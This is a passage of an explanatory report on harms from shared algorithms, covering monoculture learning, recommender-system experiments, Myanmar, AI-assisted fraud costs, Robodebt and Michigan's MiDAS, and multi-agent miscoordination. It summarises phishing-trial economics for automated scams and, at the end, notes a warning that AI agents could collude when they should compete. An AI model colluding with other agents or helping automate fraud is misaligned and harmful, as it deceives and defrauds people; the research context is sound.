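If shared data is the problem, a supplier might be able to make its models less alike on purpose. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether several accurate models can be trained on one dataset so that they rarely all fail on the same person. They studied simple yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

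One approach is to divide the data and train a separate model on each part. If each model has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about a particular applicant, two models trained on independent data will both be wrong 1 percent of the time, and three will all be wrong 0.1 percent of the time. But each model needs enough data of its own to be accurate.

Cohen and colleagues showed that it is sometimes possible to reuse the same data. Many training methods involve random choices, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. If an applicant's rejection depends mostly on those choices, running the method again may give a different answer. Surprisingly, this variety can come from replicable methods, which usually give the same result when trained on different samples with the same random choices. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for these methods, the chance that every model is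 wrong about such an applicant falls exponentially with the number of runs.

Rerunning the method doesn't help when the data is the problem. Suppose a group of qualified people makes up one in 1,000 of the population. A random sample of 1,000 records has about a 37 percent chance of including none of them, and every model trained on it may then reject the whole group. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 takes about 6,900 records. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method can avoid needing some extra data of this kind.

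This result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test it on large language models. It also requires giving different models to different customers. A lender might not like learning that a competitor using the same supplier would have approved an applicant it rejected, even though the difference gives applicants a second chance.

### When is sharing worth the risk?

Shared systems have large benefits. A supplier with many customers can afford better engineers, sees more attacks and can repair a flaw for everyone at once. A shared algorithm may also make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. Whether these benefits outweigh the risk of a common failure depends on how often such failures happen and how much harm they do.

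Suppose that 1,000 firms each use different security software, and each has a 5 percent chance a year of a break-in costing $1 million. Together they lose an average of $50 million a year. If they all switch to a better product that reduces the chance to 3 percent, they lose $30 million a year to break-ins. But a bad update stops all of them once every 20 years and costs each firm $500,000, which adds an average of $25 million a year. The total is $55 million, slightly more than before. If the bad update came only once every 50 years, the total would be $40 million, and sharing the product would be better.

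The firms probably couldn't tell which of these situations they were in, because nobody can estimate the rate of such a rare event from a few years of good service. Releasing updates in stages is attractive partly because it helps in both situations. If the supplier noticed the bad update after it had reached 1 percent of the firms, the once-in-20-years failure would add only $250,000 a year, and the total would be about $30 million.

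Staged release catches faults that appear soon after installation, as CrowdStrike's did, but misses those that appear only in rare circumstances. An unusual delay triggered AWS's defect, and Microsoft had been installing its faulty network fix for months before the November outage. Staging also takes time, and suppliers will have less of it if AI tools continue to speed up the discovery of flaws. Hurried updates may therefore become more common as delaying them becomes riskier.

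Another option is to divide the firms between two suppliers. If both products have bad updates equally often, there will be twice as many failures, each half as large, so the average loss stays the same. But some firms are likely to be working at any given time, which matters most where one firm can stand in for another. If one airline stops flying, its passengers may find seats on others, but not if every airline has stopped. A second supplier helps less if both products depend on the same cloud region, and it can be harmful if the two have to work together, as the FAA's routers did.

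Staged release does little to prevent the harm that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe, because the supplier would see no fault. A shared hiring algorithm may reject the same good applicant at every firm even while it performs better than each firm's old reviewer. Preventing this requires some independence between the firms' decisions. Different companies' models often make the same mistakes, so employers should test how often their systems reject the same qualified people before assuming that a second supplier provides that independence.

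## Do recommender systems cause harm that no single recommendation shows?

A shared hiring algorithm can do harm even when every firm that uses it is satisfied. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or songs each person sees, raise a similar worry on a larger scale. One recommendation does little, since it only puts one post above another. But Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, and ordinary participants in one experiment saw an average of 267 posts a day (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Critics blame this kind of ranking for political hatred and, in the worst case, for helping to cause mass violence.

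### How a feed ranks posts

The simplest feed is chronological and shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. Most large platforms now use engagement ranking instead. A program predicts how likely the user is to react to each available post, then puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A typical way to combine such predictions is to give each kind of reaction a weight and add them up:

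score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A photograph of a sunset has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.07. An insulting post about a politician has a 2 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.12 and appears first. Nobody programmed the system to rank insults higher, and many of the replies may come from people who disliked the post.

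The system predicts what users will do from records of what they did with earlier posts. Users can react only to posts the feed showed them, so the posts it shows today determine much of the data behind its later predictions.

This loop can lead a feed to show one of two equally good videos more often than the other. In a small example, each video starts with one click, and visitors are equally likely to click on whichever one they see. The feed shows each visitor one of the two, with a probability equal to that video's share of the clicks so far, so the chances start even. If video A gets the next click, it has two of the three clicks and the feed shows it to two visitors in three. If A also gets the click after that, the feed shows it to three visitors in four.

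After 100 further clicks, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely, a result known as Pólya's urn. About half the time, one video ends up with at least three quarters of the new clicks. If the feed kept showing the two videos equally often, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million tries.

A stricter rule can make the separation permanent. Suppose the feed tests each of the two videos on ten people, each with a 10 percent chance of clicking, and from then on shows only the video with the higher click rate. About 45 percent of the time, exactly one of the videos gets no clicks in the test. The feed never shows that video again, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Someone who inspected the winning video would find nothing wrong with it, because it is as good as the other one. Designers can weaken the loop by showing some less popular items,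 though this reduces engagement somewhat.

### Music Lab

Unlike urns, people might ignore popularity when they can judge quality for themselves. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 visitors, mostly young Americans, listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

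A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Because these people chose independently, their downloads gave a measure of each song's quality. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so any later differences between them came from chance and from people following one another.

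The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw them listed from most to least downloaded, which is closer to how a feed works.

In both runs, popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between two groups choosing independently. Both effects were stronger in the second run. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

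Comparisons between the two runs are less reliable than comparisons within each, because the website recruited visitors differently the second time. Women made up 36 percent of visitors in the first run and 74 percent in the second. Music Lab also showed everyone in a world the same list, whereas a modern feed personalises what each user sees. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

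Anyone who saw only one of the worlds would have found a hit song and could easily have explained its success afterwards. The researchers could see the role of chance only by comparing worlds, and outside an experiment there is only one. A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed some of its 12,207 participants reversed popularity rankings. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

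### What engagement ranking promotes

An undeserved hit song does little damage, but the same loop might also promote hostile posts. To find out what Twitter's ranking favoured, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants then answered questions about all the tweets in mixed order.

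Researchers usually report effects like these in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 to about the 69th.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. This suggests that the ranking wasn't simply showing people the political tweets they wanted.

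Asking users what they want might not solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by how much each reader said they valued them, hostility fell, but mostly because attacks on the reader's own side disappeared. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

The study recorded how people felt just after reading each tweet. It did not measure whether the feeling lasted, which would need longer experiments.

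### The 2020 election experiments

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, jointly ran the largest such experiments on both platforms around the 2020 American presidential election. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. However, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, as saying that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Wagner also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

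Each experiment changed one thing about how people used the platforms and compared those people with a control group. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account from one lead researcher's university, describes two of the experiments. Nyhan and colleagues ran a third. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that paid people to stop using the platforms, and *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports one in which users saw no political advertisements.

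| Change | Participants | Length | Effect on polarisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | Three months | None detected | Princeton SPIA |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Three months | None detected | Princeton SPIA |
| A third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months | None detected | Nyhan and colleagues |
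| Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | Six weeks, against one for the control group | Close to zero | Allcott and colleagues |
| No political advertisements | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | Six weeks | None detected | *The Effects of Political Advertising* |

The experiments changed what people saw and did. Users with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and those whose feeds left out reshared posts knew less about the news. People who left either platform took part in politics less, mainly online. But political attitudes barely changed. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight of their main measures, which included hostility between the parties and belief in false claims.

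These null results are informative because the samples were large enough to detect modest effects. They are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of an ordinary feed substantially changes what the average American thinks about politics. Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the results, including that civic posts made up only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw. They also point out that reducing a kind of content may not reverse the effects of earlier exposure to it.

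### Experiments on X and other platforms

Later researchers found ways to change feeds without the platforms' help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that used a language model to find hostile or antidemocratic political posts on X and move them up or down the feed. Their experiment had 1,256 American participants and lasted ten days, with altered feeds for the last seven.

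Participants rated their feelings about the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are uncertain, and the smallest plausible effects were close to zero. Participants also gave these ratings the day after a one-week change in what they saw, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

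*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. An extension changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, using one of five methods meant to improve political relations, such as favouring posts that would appeal to both parties. On average, the methods reduced hostility between the parties by only about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

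An effect that small is well within the range Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out, so the two results don't conflict. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if platforms adopted these methods for everyone, partly because people who write posts would adapt to them. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it.

These experiments tested feeds that researchers had designed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the one that X actually used. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants had to switch from their usual feed, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off.

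Turning on the recommender system shifted people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It also made them 7.4 percentage points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively. Turning it off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected hostility between the parties or which party people supported.

The asymmetry probably arose because the ranking changed whom people followed. Users who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. Those feeds contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This is direct evidence for part of the loop, because the ranking had changed what people would see even without it.

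The finding could also explain the null result of the chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram. If years of ranking had already shaped whom people followed, turning ranking off for three months would not undo that. But the effect appeared only in the quarter of participants who were already using the chronological feed, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose that feed may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

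The direction of the effect matters as well as its size. When thousands of editors lean slightly in different directions, their influences partly cancel out, but a single ranking program that leans one way pushes all its users in that direction. A small average effect can therefore still matter in a close election. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking increased the share of conservative posts in the political content shown to both Democrats and other users, though it was mostly the other users whose views changed.

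### What trials on individuals can miss

All of these trials changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else's stayed the same. This design gives a good estimate of what would happen if one more person changed feeds, but it may be a poor guide to what would happen if everybody did.

Suppose that users score 50 on a scale of political hostility when every feed uses engagement ranking. If one person switches to a chronological feed, that person's score falls to 49.5. If everyone switches, angry posts no longer reach a large audience, people write fewer of them, and the average score falls to 45. A trial that switched only a few people would find a difference of 0.5, a tenth of the effect of switching everyone, because both of its groups would still be living in the more hostile society.

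Economists call such indirect consequences "general equilibrium" effects, and Allcott and colleagues list them among the limits of their study. Milli and colleagues likewise explain that if ranking encourages people to write more hostile posts, chronological feeds will contain more of them too.

A trial can also miss harm that is concentrated in a few people. If engagement ranking drove one user in 10,000 to political violence, a trial with 23,000 participants, half of them with ranking and half without, would produce only about one extra case on average, too few to distinguish from chance. Among Facebook's 231 million American users, there would be about 23,000 cases. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant differences in the effects across groups such as people with extreme views or little digital experience, but no subgroup analysis could detect an effect that rare.

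These arguments show that a null result is compatible with a large effect on the population, but they are not evidence of one, since someone could make them after any null result. The effect on the population could also be small or in the opposite direction. According to Iyer, the chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two thirds, so switching everyone to it might make some problems worse.

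To settle the question, researchers would need to change the feeds of whole communities and compare those communities with others. Outsiders can rarely do this on the largest platforms. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms routinely run large experiments but usually don't disclose them. They propose using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and test their own feeds. That would allow more independent experiments, though Bluesky users may differ from users of older platforms.

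### Myanmar

The most serious allegation against a recommender system concerns Myanmar, where none of these experiments took place. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The army killed thousands of people, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh.

In 2018 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, and that for most users in the country Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, which concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Facebook accepted that conclusion.

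Hateful posts about the Rohingya were common on Facebook, and the company failed to deal with them adequately. Myanmar military officers also used the platform, and Facebook removed the accounts of the commander-in-chief and others in August 2018.

The evidence about ranking is much weaker. Neither investigation measured how many people saw hateful posts because an algorithm promoted them, and the mission regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in the country. It called for an independent and thorough examination of the extent to which posts had led to violence.

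Facebook's ranking may have widened the audience of the people who organised the violence against the Rohingya, but nobody knows by how much. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured anger and hostility, which makes it reasonable to suspect that Facebook's ranking made matters worse, but they studied another platform, in another country, years later. Followers of a hateful page would also have seen its posts in a chronological feed. The army had its own plans, weapons and propaganda, and persecution of the Rohingya long predated Facebook. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, much of the harm was misuse, because the people who organised the violence could have prevented it.

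### Is "catastrophic" the right word?

For the feeds tested in the United States, the evidence doesn't show catastrophic harm. The measured effects on hostility between the parties range from zero to a few hundredths of a standard deviation over months, or about two degrees on a 100-degree scale after a week. Darius and colleagues used ranking as their example of a harm that accumulates, and changes in whom people follow are one way this could happen. But Gauthier and colleagues followed people for only seven weeks, and the shift in opinion did not extend to party loyalty. Nobody has shown that such shifts keep adding up over years.

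The violence in Myanmar was a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, though it falls far short of Grey and Segerie's threshold of a tenth of the world's population. Facebook's reach and weak moderation made the platform useful to the people responsible, which is serious whatever the algorithm's role. Calling the ranking catastrophic would require evidence that many fewer people would have died or fled if Facebook had used a chronological feed. The published investigations don't provide that evidence, but they don't rule out such an effect.

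## How much harm can scale do on its own?

It is hard to tell whether small shifts in opinion add up, but small sums of money do. If a swindler takes $50 from each of a million people, the harm is $50 million, even if no victim's loss affects anyone else's. By the earlier formula, expected harm of this kind grows only in proportion to the number of actions. Fraud and automated welfare administration show how large this harm can become without a cascade, and what limits the number of actions.

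### The economics of fraud

A fraudster's expected profit is:

attempts × (success rate × average take − cost per attempt)

Attempting a fraud is profitable on average if the success rate is higher than the cost of an attempt divided by the average take. If the average take is $100 and each attempt costs $5, the fraudster has to succeed more than once in 20 tries. If the cost falls to five cents, he only has to succeed more than once in 2,000 tries. Cheaper attempts therefore make it profitable to target people who used to be too cautious or too poor to be worth the expense.

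Sending an e-mail has cost almost nothing for decades, so something else must have limited fraud by e-mail. Herley (2012), in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, argued that attackers have a problem with false positives, meaning people they pursue who never pay. According to *Why Nigeria?* (StatsChat, 2012), a statistician's account of the paper, dealing with people who answer the first e-mail and later realise what is going on takes the most effort. This explains why so many of these e-mails tell far-fetched stories about West African riches. Such stories put off nearly everyone except those most likely to pay, while a believable story would attract more replies, but mostly from people who would back out.

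Suppose a swindler sends a million e-mails for $100 in total, and each victim who pays loses $2,000. These invented numbers illustrate how the cost of handling replies affects which story the swindler tells.

| | Believable story | Far-fetched story |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 10 | 5 |
| Total take | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $25 to handle | −$5,100 | $7,400 |
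| Profit if each reply costs 10 cents to handle | $19,800 | $9,890 |

When each reply costs the swindler $25, he chooses the far-fetched story and five people lose money. At 10 cents a reply, the believable story is more profitable and ten people lose money, although the e-mails are no more persuasive.

Herley also showed that the number of victims an attacker can profitably find may fall much faster than the share of vulnerable people in the population. A tenfold drop in that share can cut the number found a thousandfold. The number of attempts worth making can therefore change abruptly when costs change.

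### How AI changes the costs

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link or give away a password, and spear phishing tailors each message to its recipient. In Heiding, Lermen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 101 people recruited mostly around universities each received one of four kinds of e-mail. Twelve percent of those who got an ordinary phishing e-mail clicked the link. The rate was 54 percent for e-mails written by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated ones, and 56 percent for automated ones checked by a person. With about 25 people in each group, the last three rates are indistinguishable. The participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing e-mails, which may have made them less suspicious.

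Heiding and colleagues estimated that each expert e-mail takes 30 minutes of work, while each automated one takes one minute of human time and five cents. At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which they used for a low-wage fraudster, the expert e-mail costs about $2.75 and the automated one about 14 cents. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136, so the expert needs about 2 percent of recipients to pay to break even, while the automated system needs only about 0.1 percent. They also assumed that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a payment, which means about 1.3 percent of recipients would pay in either case. At that rate, the expert loses money and the automated system makes a profit.

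The fraudster would also have to build the system, at an estimated cost of $16,120. They would need about 10,000 targets to recover that cost at the middle conversion rate, and about 54,000 at the lowest rate considered.

These profit estimates are probably too high. The 2.35 percent comes from legitimate online marketing, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. That omission is serious because, by Herley's argument, work after the first reply may be the larger part of the cost.

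Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much bigger trial as part of security training at a German university with 7,741 employees. They used small language models that anyone can download to send tailored e-mails to 3,310 people, and 10 percent clicked, compared with about 4 percent of those who received a generic message. But when a researcher tailored the e-mails, 24 percent of 100 recipients clicked.

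The automated e-mails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. The researcher spent seven minutes on each e-mail, which comes to about $2.60 per click even at the Russian wage. The automated e-mails were less persuasive, but the researcher's cost almost nine times as much per click. The click rate may be an underestimate, because the university had warned its staff to expect phishing exercises and newer models would probably write better. However, the university's spam filter let the messages through by arrangement, and the trial measured clicks rather than losses.

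There is less evidence about the conversations that follow a first contact. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied frauds in which criminals befriend or court someone for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations. Most were low-level workers, many of whom had been trafficked. At one operation in Myanmar, 87 percent of the roughly 300 staff did the routine work of finding people and winning their trust.

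Gressel and colleagues then asked 22 people to exchange messages for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten people (46 percent) did so for the AI and four (18 percent) for the human. This is weak evidence about fraud because the sample was small, the participants had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, the human partners weren't professional scammers, and installing a free app is very different from handing over savings.

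The staffing figure may be more informative. If AI did all of the routine work at no cost, the operation would need about an eighth as many workers per victim. The need for senior staff to take the money, launder it and run the business would still limit its growth, unless someone automated those tasks too.

The routine conversations are already cheap. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, simulated a small marketplace fraud and spent about 2.5 cents for each payment the simulated seller obtained. AI models played both the buyers and the sellers, so the study doesn't show how many real people would pay. But it suggests that 10 cents a reply, the lower figure in the table, is realistic for short exchanges.

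### What the loss figures show

Americans filed just over a million complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported $20.9 billion in losses, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Losses at that rate equal one Knight Capital loss about every eight days. For the same year, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The two totals can't simply be added, because the FTC also collects reports from other government agencies.

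Many victims never report their losses. The FTC estimated that the true cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion (*Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, The Spokesman-Review). The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put the 2025 cost of online crime at $148.2 billion in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are far above reported losses and depend heavily on assumptions about victims who don't report.

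The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of the reported total. The bureau said this could be an undercount, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and that seems likely because most victims can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them. But a mention of AI doesn't show that AI caused the loss, since the scam may have offered a fake investment in AI. The Consumer Federation estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. Its estimate of total losses is also about seven times the FBI's, so the $6.3 billion figure gives no separate evidence about AI's share.

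The AI-linked losses also don't look like many small thefts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud accounted for $632 million of these losses, an average of more than $140,000 each. People who lose $35 are less likely to complain, so small thefts may be missing from the data. The 4 percent also excludes older automation such as automatic diallers.

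The trials are good evidence that AI makes fraud attempts cheaper, and the totals show that reported fraud is growing, but neither shows how much of the growth comes from automation.

### Robodebt

Herley's fraudsters have a reason to avoid false positives, because each one wastes their time. A government agency that wrongly accuses somebody may lose almost nothing, at least at first, and may even record the false debt as money saved.

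From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover suspected welfare overpayments. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records generally gave only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply evidence such as old payslips, the scheme spread the total evenly over the period and recalculated the benefits. The government then demanded that the person repay the difference.

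Averaging gives the right answer only when income is steady. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone has no work for half the year and correctly receives A$500 in each of those 13 fortnights. In the other half, this person earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. The annual income is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income the benefit would have been only A$50, and the calculation produces a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. The person owes nothing. (The rates are simplified, but the error works in the same way at the real ones.)

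Anyone who earned most of their money while off benefits would appear to have earned too much while on them. These errors didn't cancel out across the population, so applying the rule to more people produced more false debts.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, into the scheme. Her *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The two central findings were that the scheme produced inaccurate results and that it broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme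 cruel and crude*. That averages about A$4,000 a person, and about 250 new people a day for more than four years.

The program did only simple arithmetic, but the government had given it the authority to turn an estimate into a debt, and it applied the same mistake to everyone.

The scheme continued even though its problem was publicly known. By the end of 2016 it was under heavy public criticism, according to the summary in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that several oversight bodies held inquiries and that a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals. But each tribunal decision settled one person's debt and left the rule in place for everyone else. Holmes also criticised the offices of the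 Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, both of which were supposed to check the government.

Many recipients couldn't respond to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. When they didn't reply, the scheme used the average, so it worked worst for the people least able to object. The government sometimes passed the debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to mention the penalties for not paying. Holmes found remarkably little interest within the government in whether the scheme was legal.

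In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based only on averaged income. The following year it settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaged income.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

In 2013, Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. From late 2013 to mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, or roughly 2,500 a month, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93 percent of the accusations it reviewed were wrong.

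That rate may not apply to all 53,633 cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that it covered decisions the computer had made between October 2013 and early August 2015, and staff may have made fewer errors in the cases they worked on. Counts of the people harmed also differ. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reported that at least 20,000 people were falsely accused, while Bridge Michigan later reported that the system had flagged 40,000 people for improper payments although their claims were valid.

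The cause differed from Robodebt's. Government Technology reported a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system, so it often accused people without the information it needed. No staff were actively overseeing its decisions. Robodebt correctly applied an unlawful rule, which better data checks would not have fixed.

In both places, people accused of fraud had to prove that the computer was wrong. Michigan Public (2016) reported that people in Michigan had 30 days to contest a finding of fraud, and that the state could then take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages or tax refunds. The state's Auditor General found that many of them never received a notice. Only 8 percent of the fraud findings that were appealed were upheld.

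Appeals also took longer than the automated accusations. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency did not say until autumn 2015 that its employees would start checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

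### What stops harm that adds up

Checking would have been easy in Michigan. The rare faults discussed earlier might not appear in a million tests, but a few checks would almost certainly expose a system that is wrong 93 percent of the time. If a clerk had checked five accusations at random before the agency sent out thousands, the chance of finding all five correct would have been about two in a million.

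Detecting fraud is harder because the fraudster is trying to hide, but a defence can help without catching every attempt, because it can act on any term in the profit formula. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, which lowers the success rate even if people keep clicking, because a stolen password is no longer enough to get in. Warnings can reduce the average take by reaching victims before they send more money. The FBI warned more than 8,000 people and estimated that this prevented over $500 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is only about 2 percent of what Americans reported losing in 2025.

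Budgets also limit fraud. A fraudster stops when the next attempt costs more than it is likely to bring in, and cheap AI weakens that limit. The FTC notes that when people move money to "protect" it from a supposed security threat, the only limit on their losses is often the money they have available. Banks can lower that limit by delaying or capping unusual transfers.

Neither welfare agency faced a comparable cost for its mistakes while it was making them. Making an agency pay compensation for each false accusation from its own budget would create such a cost, and so would limiting how many accusations it can issue before someone checks a sample. Either measure would also slow down correct decisions, and an agency that feared having to pay compensation might let real fraud pass. With error rates like Michigan's, those drawbacks seem acceptable.

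Appeals correct few errors on their own, but they can warn an agency that its rule is faulty. Suppose an agency raises 1,000 false debts, and 50 people appeal and win. If it cancels only those debts, 950 people still have to pay. If it treats a run of lost appeals as a reason to suspend the rule, it can correct the other 950 and prevent more false debts. Michigan and Australia both had this warning. Michigan was losing more than nine in ten of the fraud appeals that judges decided, and Australia's tribunal had repeatedly ruled against the government.

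Complaints are a reliable warning only if the people harmed are able to make them. Someone who never receives a notice can't appeal, and a person in distress may pay a false debt to make the letters stop. A low number of complaints may therefore mean that few people were harmed or that few could object. Agencies can find out which by contacting a random sample of the people who didn't respond. Group lawsuits also help, because one person with a lawyer can challenge a rule on behalf of people who couldn't do so alone. In Australia, the debts of people who had never appealed went to zero along with everyone else's.

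## Do groups of AI agents fail in ways that tests of one agent miss?

Each Robodebt calculation was independent of the others, so an official could have found the error by checking a few debts. Checking one system at a time works less well when systems respond to one another, because the harm may come from their interaction. This limitation matters more as companies deploy AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact.

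### How interaction creates new failures

Agents that share a goal can still choose incompatible ways of reaching it, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. In one experiment, they trained one language model on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of moving left. When the two shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each convention works when everyone follows it, so each trained model would probably have passed a test on its own country's rules.

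Hammond and colleagues designed the experiment to produce a clash, so it doesn't show how often real agents will clash. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, except where decisions are too fast for that. But they warn that more capable systems could worsen conflict between agents with different goals and collusion between agents that should be competing.

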